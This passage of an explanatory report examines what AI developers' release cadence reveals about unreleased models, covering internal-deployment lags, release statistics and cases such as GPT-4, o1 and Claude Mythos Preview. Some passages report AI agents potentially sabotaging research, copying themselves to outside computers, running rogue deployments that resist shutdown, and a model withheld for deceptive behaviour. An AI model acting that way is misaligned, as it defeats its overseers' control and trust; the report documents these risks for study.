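# What the pace of AI releases reveals about a developer's unreleased capabilities

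## What is release cadence, and why read it as a sign of hidden capability?

Release cadence is how often an AI developer makes new models or products publicly available. Release dates are public, but most of what a company can build is not, so people try to infer its hidden capabilities from the dates. Suppose a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, used to release a model every two months but has now released nothing for six. The company may have a stronger working model and be choosing not to release it, which is withholding. Its development may have stalled or failed, leaving it with nothing substantially better to offer, which is stagnation. Or there may be a more ordinary cause, such as a change of product plans. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right from the release dates alone.

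### From training run to public release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into stages that often overlap. The developer first collects and cleans data, then pre-trains the model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, images and other material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge but little polish. Outsiders see almost nothing of this, though some hear rumours. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck mentions getting good gossip about one company from friends who work at another.

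Post-training comes next. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards it for good outputs, testing it in between, until the results meet its specifications. This stage has no natural end, so the developer decides when the model is good enough and can keep going if it wants a better one. The developer also builds the surrounding system, including the interface, the content filters and the software that lets the model use tools.

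A company's own staff or systems usually start using a model well before its public release, a stage called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) says only that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 "appear" to have gone through such a period, and outsiders often cannot confirm this even afterward. The paper also points out that a model can be used internally without ever being released.

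Testing overlaps with internal use, and a few outsiders sometimes get access to the model at this stage. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* (METR, 2026) dates its observations to September 23. Anthropic released the model on November 9, the same day METR published the summary. METR judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers, but the model existed for at least 47 days before the general public could read an evaluation of it.

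After testing, a developer may give a model a limited release to selected outside organisations, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Outsiders can usually see that this has happened, but most cannot try the model. Everyone can see a public release.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why a model becomes so much more visible once it is released. A model on the market generates user reports, independent analysis, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors, whatever the company chooses to disclose, while information about an internal model comes out only when the company allows it. They add that internal systems have no customers who need stable versions, so staff can keep adjusting and recombining them. That makes even the start of internal deployment hard to date. A developer could count it from when three engineers first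 try an early snapshot or from when half the company depends on the model.

Researchers also disagree about what "internal deployment" covers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for systems that only the developing organisation can use, as do Kwon and Casper. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. The broader definition is more useful for reading release dates, because under the narrow one internal deployment ends on release day even if the model goes on doing the same work for its developer.

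### Release gap, internal-public lag and capability gap

Three quantities are easy to run together here:

- The release gap is the time between two successive public releases by one developer, counted by a stated rule (one has to decide, for instance, whether a minor update counts).
- The internal-public lag is the time from a model's first internal deployment to its public release.
- The capability gap is how much stronger a developer's best internal model is than its best public one at a given moment.

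Anyone can compute the release gap from announcements. The lag becomes known later, if the developer publishes the dates. People mainly want to know the capability gap, which outsiders can rarely measure.

A developer's hidden capability can grow even when its release schedule stays the same. Suppose capability is measured on a single scale, a developer's best internal model gains one point a month, and every model spends three months inside the company before its public release. On release day, the company already has a model three points better than the one it releases. If internal progress speeds up to three points a month and the lag stays at three months, that lead grows to nine points, with no change in the release dates. Outsiders eventually get a clue, three months late, because each new public model improves more on the last one.

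The capability gap also grows between releases, since the public model stays the same while internal work continues. If *v* is internal progress per month, *L* is the lag and *R* is the release gap, the capability gap is *v* × *L* just after a release and *v* × (*L* + *R*) just before the next one. At the original speed of one point a month, with a three-month lag, a developer that releases every two months has a capability gap that grows from three points to five between releases. If it then releases nothing for six months while internal work continues at the same speed, the gap reaches nine. But if the same six-month pause happens because nothing it has built beats the last public model, the gap is zero throughout.

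This arithmetic only illustrates the mechanism, because real capability does not sit on one scale and real progress is uneven, but the change in speed is real. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Mythos 5.2 is known to have existed for 47 days before its release. At double speed, those days cover as much progress as 94 days at the older pace, with an uncertainty range of about 61 to 141 days. An outsider who saw the same delay as in earlier years would therefore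 probably be wrong to conclude that the company was hiding no more than before.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

Another way to gauge what is hidden is Buck's guess that working inside a frontier company is about as informative for safety work as seeing 2.5 months into the future from outside. This is a personal estimate, and Buck's good contacts already give Buck a better outside view than most people have, though company staff Buck asked gave a similar median. The estimate covers safety practice and company attitudes as well as model capability, so it does not measure the lag itself. Buck also notes that once progress accelerates, two months may contain far more information than they do now.

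### Why an unreleased model matters

Most products, such as cars, pose little risk to the public until they are sold. AI differs mainly because of AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the engineering and research that produce better AI systems. A model can do this work without any outside customers.

Stix and colleagues argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour inside an AI company, so a model that can do part of their work is worth a great deal to its owner. In their account, the company with the best such model improves its next model faster, and can then use that one to extend its lead further. That company also has a reason to release less, because its customers include its competitors. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, expect that this reluctance could widen the gap between internal and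 public capability. *AI 2027*, a much-discussed narrative forecast, follows a company that does much of its decisive work on models the public cannot use.

Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of public deployment. The models a company uses in its own research this year affect which products exist next year and how soon they arrive, so even people who care only about public systems have a reason to care about private ones.

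Some of the dangers need no feedback loop. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* lists three: thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, and an AI agent working inside the company may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. If staff have been using the model for months, a safety test just before public release comes too late for all three.

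In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to shut them down. That finding is fairly mild, but METR also expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to grow substantially within months. The March findings are therefore weak evidence about a model that a developer is running in December.

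Competition may be a reason to worry less about hidden capabilities. Buck, an outsider who talks to company researchers all the time, thinks it pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them, and feels well enough informed at the moment to make reasonable decisions. On this view, the gap between released and unreleased capabilities is real but small. The argument depends on rivals being close. If one company pulled clearly ahead, perhaps because its AI was speeding up its research, it could delay its releases, and outsiders would know less about its capabilities just when they most needed to know.

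### What AI researchers expect

Whether developers would in fact keep such models to themselves is a matter on which researchers differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had left one; most of the others were academics. Among much else, the interviewers asked what companies would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Twenty gave a clear answer. Half of the twenty expected companies to keep it internal and a fifth expected them to deploy it publicly. The other six gave mixed answers, and three of those thought it would vary by company. (The study's abstract has a higher figure, 17 of 25, for the looser claim that companies or governments will *increasingly* reserve such systems for internal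 use.)

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing the model would help competitors. Computing power came up in ten, because chips that serve customers aren't available for research. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Security and the spread of capabilities came up in six, including the worry that others would use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. One academic expected developers to use distillation themselves, withholding their largest model and selling smaller ones distilled from it. Releases could then continue on schedule while the best model stayed private.

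On the other side, money came up in ten interviews. AI companies need revenue and new investment, and one startup founder in the study said, "Holding a model back is expensive." Seven participants thought governments might intervene, with suggestions ranging from gradual transparency rules to an FBI raid, which one researcher described. Six pointed to differences in business model and culture. Four thought a model earns more when outside specialists use it, because AI companies know little about most other fields, and three doubted that anyone could keep the secret for long.

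The percentages deserve little weight. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part, the sample was not random, and several participants were invited because they had published on self-improving AI. An AI model sorted the answers into categories. The participants' reasons are more useful than the tallies because each depends on conditions that can change, such as how close the competition is or how scarce chips are. Events since then give the minority some support. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 within seven weeks of METR's observations. Lorica reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in the company's progress at the time. Evidently a model can be useful for AI research and still go on sale. The release date doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 was the best model Anthropic had by then.

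AI R&D automation could thus lead a company to release less, because its best model is more valuable used internally, or to release more, because AI is doing the engineering. An outsider therefore needs to know what it means when a developer's releases slow down, and what it means when its shipping speed, the rate at which it delivers products, features and code, becomes unusually high.

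## How often do frontier developers release models, and when is a gap unusual?

Whether a developer's releases look slow depends on what pace is normal, and that depends on which releases are counted. Since August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have typically released a new top model about every two months, while Google, Meta and DeepSeek have been slower or less regular. Other reasonable ways of counting give some of the same companies gaps of about three weeks, or of more than a year.

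### The record since 2023

The research group Epoch AI publishes a table of model release dates and scores that runs from February 2023 to August 13, 2026. The scores come from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. One workable rule is to count a release only if it scores higher than everything the same developer had released before, treating launches a day apart as one. That rule gives the following record:

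| Developer | Releases that set a new company best | Median gap (days) | Longest gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 | 58 | 392, GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024 version) |
| Anthropic | 14 | 73 | 204, Claude Instant to Claude 3 Opus |
| Google | 11 | 113 | 210, PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| DeepSeek | 10 | 124 | 233, V2 to V3 |
| Meta | 8 | 144 | 368, Llama 4 to Muse Spark |

Eight of these 52 gaps lasted more than 180 days. Long gaps were ordinary in 2023, but only one of the eight, Meta's year between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, began after 2024. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the industry for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months.

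The rule gives some odd results. It includes Claude Instant, which outscored Claude 2 despite being a small, cheap model, but excludes GPT-5.6 because its best version scored 0.65 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, a difference well within the margin of error. Revised scores can also change which model holds a record. Claude Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro in the table used here but was slightly behind it in an earlier one. The dates need checking too, since a version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled November 2023 is dated January 2024.

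Releases have continued since the table ends. Anthropic's *Release notes* list Fable 5.1 on September 1. Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page presents it as the current version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists V4.1 Flash on September 10 and an update to it on October 17. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* show a Gemini 4 model in use by November 23.

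### Why published counts disagree

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts 13 major releases by Anthropic, 11 by OpenAI, 8 by Google, 7 by Meta and 5 by DeepSeek from the start of 2023 to June 2026. SwiftAlerts compiled the tally to check a remark by the business professor Ethan Mollick that AI self-improvement should make a developer ship faster. Its stated rule is to count flagships and major new versions but leave out point releases, which are small upgrades such as 4.7 to 4.8, yet its examples of what counts include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. DeepSeek's own log lists 15 dated model updates between May 2024 and the day of the tally, three times the number SwiftAlerts counted over a longer period.

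Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), an automatically generated report based on a public release tracker, is at the other extreme. It covers 223 releases from ten developers since 2018, 63 of them from OpenAI. The annual total rose from 21 in 2023 to 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025. There were 55 releases in the first seven months of 2026, which would make about 94 for the year if that pace holds. By this count, releases are still becoming more frequent, but annual growth has fallen from 162% in 2024 to a projected rate of about 12% in 2026.

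Much of the apparent acceleration comes from counting all companies' releases together. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers and found that the average gap between releases across the industry fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. Eight developers that each release a model every 56 days would together average one a week. Individual companies' gaps shrank more slowly, though still by a lot. Anthropic's average gap fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026, and OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 to 35.

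Segreto also doubts that the halving can continue, because part of the last one came from a switch to point releases, which a company can make only once. The investor Tunguz found no upward trend in the major developers' monthly releases from November 2025 on, and a gap of about three and a half months between large steps in capability. Segreto and Tunguz can both be right if most of the speed-up had happened by then.

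Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, with a score far above Llama 4's, and Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, a week before Segreto's data end. Yet SwiftAlerts gave Meta a release rate of zero, and Segreto wrote in July that it had gone "fifteen months and counting" without a frontier language model. Both may have missed the releases because of the new name. Anyone who relied on these counts to ask whether Meta was stuck or hiding something would have been trying to explain a gap that had already ended.

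### How the counting rule changes the trend

The typical gap between Anthropic's launches depends heavily on which models are counted. If every new model counts, including the small and cheap ones, there were 16 launches from August 2025 to November 2026, with a median gap of 24 days. If only the top model at the time counts (Opus until Fable appeared in June 2026, then Fable), there were eight launches, with a median gap of 70 days. If only whole version numbers count, the gap from Claude 4 to Fable 5 was 383 days.

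The direction of the trend can also depend on which releases are counted. Between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic released a model every 39 days on average and a new top model every 49. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, the averages were 22 days and about 77 days. Anthropic therefore sped up if all its models are counted, but slowed down if only its top models are. The 77-day average rests on just two gaps, so it is weak evidence of a real slowdown. Still, someone looking for hidden capability would care more about the top models, and a count of all releases would have misled them about the trend.

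Google releases models in stages, so the length of a gap depends on which version counts as the release. According to Google's release notes, Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared as an experimental version on March 25, 2025, then as a series of previews, and as a stable product on June 17. Gemini 3 Pro appeared as a preview on November 18. That was 238 days after the experimental version of 2.5 Pro and 154 days after the stable one, so a 180-day threshold would flag the gap only if it were measured from the experimental version. A rule that counted only stable versions would miss Gemini 3 Pro, because Google replaced it with 3.1 Pro while it was still a preview.

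Counting only flagship models can also make the gaps between a developer's releases look longer. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, Google released no new Pro model for at least 175 days, but in that time it released three models in its cheaper Flash line, and the last of them outscored 3.1 Pro. Similarly, DeepSeek's V4 came 484 days after V3 but 144 days after V3.2.

Some events are hard to count under any rule. Claude Mythos Preview is absent from Anthropic's release notes because it was a limited release. Anthropic also suspended access to Fable 5 three days after its launch and restored it on July 1. Customers went without the model for 19 days, but this didn't change its release date or any gap calculated from it.

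The most useful practice is probably to choose a rule for which releases count before looking at the dates, then check whether a surprising result holds under a different rule. For questions about hidden capability, a rule based on each developer's best model is the better starting point.

### Why more releases can look like faster progress

Frequent releases can also distort measurements of capability itself. Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several possible curves to past scores on four measures and tested how well each predicted later scores. It prepared the data in four ways:

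- **State of the art on release** keeps only the models that beat every earlier one, with one data point for each.
- **Named releases** keeps the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record.
- **Daily max** gives every day the score of the best model available on that day, so the line is flat between records and jumps at each one.
- **Daily interpolated** draws a straight line from each record to the next, so the score rises gradually between them.

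Suppose a developer's internal capability rises by one point a month for two years. In the first year it releases its best model every six months, starting at 0 points. In the second year it releases one every month, starting at 12. Under daily max, the public score is 0 for half of the first year and 6 for the other half, an average of 3. In the second year it climbs from 12 to 23 and averages 17.5. The average rises by 14.5 points, although internal capability rose by only 12 points in a year. The extra 2.5 points appear because the public was using older models in the first year. Interpolation removes them, giving yearly averages of 6 and 18, a difference of 12.

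Keeping only record-setting models has its own weakness, because benchmark scores are noisy and a developer that releases more models has more chances at a lucky high score. Periods with many releases also supply more data points, so they influence the fitted line more. Epoch AI therefore also calculated its prediction errors day by day, so that those periods would not count for more.

Its main result held under all four preparations. On three of the four measures, progress became two to three times as fast around the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with tight limits on attempts, showed no acceleration. So the speed-up in measured capability isn't just a product of more frequent releases, although the three measures that show it focus heavily on mathematics and programming.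 In its later analysis, Epoch AI estimated the pace at 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models.

### How long a gap can chance produce?

A developer might have a median gap of 72 days, close to Anthropic's in the table above. How surprising a gap of more than 180 days would be then depends on how regular its releases are.

The simplest assumption is that releases are timed randomly, with a release equally likely every day no matter how long ago the last one was. Half of all gaps are then longer than the median, a quarter are longer than twice the median, and so on. For a median *m*, the chance that a gap exceeds *t* days is 2^(−*t*/*m*). Here 180 days is 2.5 times the median, so 2^(−2.5), or about 18%, of gaps would be longer than that even if nothing unusual were happening.

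Real development is more regular than that, because a new model has to go through several stages and can't appear the day after the last one by sheer luck. A gamma distribution of shape 4 captures this roughly. It treats each gap as the sum of four random waits with the same average length, such as training, post-training, testing and launch preparation. A very long gap then needs several stages to run late, or one to run extremely late. The chance of exceeding *t* is

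e^(−*x*) (1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6), where *x* = *t*/*θ*

and *θ* is the average length of one stage. A median of 72 days requires stages of about 19.6 days, which makes *x* about 9.18 and the probability about 0.02. The same gap is about nine times less likely than under random timing.

The second model seems closer to how the two leading developers behave. To estimate the shape, divide the average gap by the standard deviation of the gaps and square the result. The seven gaps between OpenAI's numbered flagships from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra give a shape of about 5, and the seven between Anthropic's top models give about 4.4. These estimates are loose because each uses only seven gaps. They also depend on which models are counted. Counting all of Anthropic's models lowers its shape to about 2.3, because mixing several product lines makes the timing look more random than it is for any one of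 them.

A 2% event is strong evidence that something has changed only if one picked the developer and the gap in advance. People usually notice a gap because it is long, after watching several companies for years. If someone follows five developers through five gaps each, the chance that at least one of the 25 gaps exceeds 180 days is 1 − (1 − 0.02)^25, or about 40%, even if none of the developers has changed anything. Under purely random timing, the chance is 99%.

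### Gaps that have not ended

The gap that people want to interpret is usually still going on, so its final length is unknown. If a developer has released nothing for 120 days, the gap will be at least 120 days. Leaving it out of the record discards the most important observation, while recording it as a completed 120-day gap makes the developer look faster than it is. Statisticians call such an observation censored. The standard methods for analyzing survival times in medicine handle it properly by using the fact that no release had happened by day 120.

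The chance that a gap will exceed 180 days also depends on how long it has already lasted. With the same 72-day median, suppose 120 days have passed without a release. If timing is purely random, the time already waited doesn't affect how much longer the wait will last, and the chance of the gap exceeding 180 days is about 56%. Under the more regular model it is about 13%, because by day 120 the next release is probably close. The original figures of 18% and 2% apply only at the start of a gap.

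Long gaps take up more of the calendar than short ones, so an outsider who checks on a developer on a random day will find it in a longer-than-typical gap more often than the list of past gaps would suggest. Under random timing, only 18% of gaps exceed 180 days, but they cover about 48% of all days. Under the regular model, 2% of gaps exceed 180 days, and they cover about 5% of days.

When Epoch AI's table ended on August 13, 2026, OpenAI had gone 112 days without releasing a model that beat GPT-5.5 Pro, nearly twice its median gap of 58 days. Counting new version numbers instead, its last release, GPT-5.6, was only 35 days old, and GPT-6 Astra followed three weeks later.

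### When the release policy changes

All of these probabilities assume that the developer still releases models the way it did before. In 2026, OpenAI gave a clear sign that it might not. In August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* reports that OpenAI said that month it would reassess how it develops new frontier models. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing and released the model first to a limited set of organisations.

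OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 56 days after GPT-5.6, exactly the median gap between its flagships since GPT-5, although Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* judged at the time that the company had fallen behind its rivals. OpenAI had openly held Astra back for testing. Without that delay the gap would presumably have been shorter than normal, but nobody could have worked that out from the release dates.

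A permanent change in policy can be just as hard to see. Suppose a developer that releases a model every 56 days adds 60 days of testing to every future model, while it continues training the next ones. The first gap after the change is 116 days. Later gaps are 56 days again, because the models at both ends went through the same extra testing. But every model now spends 60 more days inside the company, and the capability gap is larger. If testing instead ties up the people or chips needed for the next model, every gap grows. After a single long gap, an outsider can't tell which of these has happened, and the record of releases from before the change doesn't help.

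## How long have developers held strong models before releasing them?

In the cases with usable dates, frontier developers have held strong models for between a few weeks and about seven months before releasing them. Some published figures are higher, but they count from an early research result rather than a working model. Developers rarely announce when staff first used a model, so outsiders have to infer the date from safety documents, executives' remarks and the dates testers got access.

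Some strong models were never sold under their own names. For those, the table gives the time until the public could use a model of roughly the same ability.

| Model | Earliest known internal date | Developer announced it | Public got it, or an equal | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022, training finished | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023, early research; August 28, 2024, a version with testers | September 12, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 15 days to 10 months |
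| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | January to April 2024, training | June 2024 | June 2024, improved in October | 2 to 9 months |
| Olympiad model (OpenAI) | July 2025 at the latest | July 19, 2025 | Late November 2025, from DeepSeek | At least 4 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 24, 2026, staff use | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 105 days |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | August 28, 2026, in training | September 8, 2026 | Not known | At least 39 days |

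### GPT-4 and o1

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released the model on March 14, 2023, between 195 and 225 days later. During that time, the company tested the model, including with hostile prompts, and adjusted its behaviour, so staff in August had an early version of what customers got in March. The dates don't show how much of the delay was due to this work rather than waiting.

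Outsiders underestimated OpenAI during those months. When ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022, it ran on the older GPT-3.5, but OpenAI had already had the stronger GPT-4 for at least three months. Some ChatGPT users then used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft built it into its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and confirmed this only on the day of GPT-4's official release.

OpenAI held o1, its first reasoning model, for somewhere between 15 days and ten months before releasing it. The press reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 the following September. Buck and Anders, in the Redwood Research post that offers the 2.5-month estimate, treat Q* as the start of o1 and conclude that OpenAI kept the model secret for ten months. But OpenAI presumably spent part of that time turning a promising method into something that worked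 across many subjects, and it may have had nothing it could sell in November 2023. The lower figure is based on the date METR received o1-mini, the smaller version, which was August 28, 2024, 15 days before the launch. Outsiders knew the project's name for most of those ten months but had no way to tell how good it was.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the olympiad model

People disagree about how long Anthropic held Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it because of an ambiguous statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote in January 2025 that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago". By then Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and an improved one in October. If Amodei meant the June model, Anthropic held it for two to five months. If he meant the October model, it was six to nine months. He also didn't say whether he was counting from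 the end of pre-training or of post-training. The longest of these estimates is longer than OpenAI held GPT-4, while the shortest is not unusual.

OpenAI announced its mathematics-olympiad model long before offering that capability to anyone. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei reported that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. He added that OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5 came out 19 days later, and anyone who knew only the release dates could have mistaken it for OpenAI's best model. In late November, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone could download and which achieved a gold-level score on the same problems. The public therefore got this capability at least four months after OpenAI did, plus however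 long OpenAI's model had existed before the announcement.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published unusually exact dates for Claude Mythos Preview. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs in training suggested such strong abilities that the company held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use the model widely. The review was meant to ensure that the model would not damage internal systems. Staff got the first early version on February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on April 7, and offered it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* puts the initial number of partners at more than 40 organisations and notes that no regulator had forced the restriction.

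Outsiders could not have inferred this from the release dates. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, and its staff began using a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, just 19 days later. Its February risk report discussed no model more capable than Opus 4.6. Anthropic then kept to its normal release pace, releasing Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 while it held Mythos Preview back.

When the public caught up depends on the ability. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reported this as the end of the restriction on models of this class. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a restricted successor to Mythos Preview, but has extra safeguards. For most kinds of work, the public therefore waited 105 days from the first internal use.

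The wait was longer for cybersecurity, which was the main reason Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview. Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so it performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, from September 3, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the hacking tests Anthropic had run on Mythos 5. OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra to all its paying ChatGPT subscribers within days, more than six months after February 24, though its safeguards may still have kept customers from using much of the model's hacking ability.

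Limited releases make it hard to measure how long a developer held a model before releasing it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post written four months after Anthropic staff began using Mythos, still counts the model as unreleased, arguing that access for a few partners misses most of the benefits of public access. The post tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, partly because a wide capability gap between internal and public models leaves society less time to understand the technology and react.

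Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos is the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from public use altogether. OpenAI held GPT-2 back in 2019 out of general caution, since it did not know how the model might affect systems built on the assumption that text comes from humans. Mowshowitz thinks that worry was reasonable at the time, but describes GPT-2 as harmless in hindsight. An announced hold is good evidence that the developer has a working model and is worried about it, but weaker evidence that the worry is correct.

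### Models known only by their results

Outsiders sometimes learn about an unreleased model from its output. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a solution to a famous open problem in mathematics: whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The solution came from an internal model that OpenAI described as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reported that the public had no access to the model.

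The dates are striking:

- August 28: OpenAI began training the model.
- September 1: after hearing rumours that others had solved two such problems, it set groups of AI agents running on the model to work.
- September 3: it introduced GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", giving access first to a limited set of organisations and promising it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days.
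- September 5: the agents finished the proof, about 88 hours after the first of them had started.
- September 8: OpenAI announced the result.

OpenAI was therefore already using a stronger model when it launched the one that was about to become its best public model. The release gap before GPT-6 Astra was perfectly normal, and the capability gap at launch was large enough to include a Millennium Prize problem. (OpenAI does not say whether it trained the new model from scratch or started from an existing base, which could be months older than August 28.)

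A result like this shows the minimum that the developer's internal models can do, but part of the achievement may come from spending. About 10,000 agents worked at once to find the proof, and they produced some 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on this one problem. Few outsiders could have paid for that even with the same model. The results that OpenAI released in October are stronger evidence of unreleased capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, put the number at 722 papers, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average cost of a result as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Plenty of mathematicians could afford that, but they didn't have the model. To measure the gap properly, someone would have to give GPT-6 Astra the same problems and the same amount of computing.

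On October 6, 39 days after training began, OpenAI was still working to release that model. It introduced GPT-6.2 Astra in November, but neither the name nor the date shows whether this was the model behind the proofs. If it was, OpenAI released it at most 85 days after training began, since Mowshowitz (2026) was already reviewing its safety documentation in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* on November 21. OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its "first externally released model" to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It may have specified "externally released" because internal models had crossed the threshold earlier, or only to be precise.

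Anthropic's mathematical results are harder to use as evidence of how long it held strong models. In August, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) credited an "unreleased research version of Claude" with progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. That version tried and failed to prove the hypothesis itself. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the full hypothesis with Claude. He released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. This proof may also have come from an unreleased model, but *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (The Straits Times, 2026) does not name the version used, and Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public 11 days earlier. The proof also involved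 an expert who went back and forth with the model, so it does not establish that Anthropic had a much stronger unreleased model by then.

OpenAI reportedly built GPT-6.1 Astra and then cancelled its release because it behaved deceptively (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). A model that is never released has no release lag to measure, and any average over released models leaves it out.

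### Launches that surprised people inside the companies

A launch that surprises everyone doesn't prove that the developer was hiding something. ChatGPT is the best-known example. Buck and Anders recall that its success seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it, as well as people like Buck who had already talked to similar chatbots. They had seen the capability but failed to predict how the public would respond. OpenAI did have a stronger model, GPT-4, hidden at the time, but the surprise was about ChatGPT.

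DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, surprised people for another reason, which is that they had underestimated DeepSeek. The model was much better than most people expected, including employees of American AI companies, whose knowledge of their own models didn't help them much in judging a Chinese competitor. Their surprise doesn't show that DeepSeek had held the model back, because a model released the week it is ready can be just as surprising as one held for half a year.

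Concealment can also happen without much surprise at the end. People had been speculating about Q* for ten months when o1 appeared.

### How long testing takes

Even a developer in a hurry needs some time between having a model and selling it. The dates on which outside testers first received a version give a floor for that time, because the model must have existed by then. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published dates with help from Claude Opus 4.6 and checked a sample of them. Seven of the models have dates clear enough to calculate a floor:

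| Model | Outside testers had a version by | Launch | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Early March 2024 | May 13, 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| o1 (mini version) | August 28, 2024 | September 12, 2024 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 | July 10, 2025 | August 7, 2025 | 28 days |
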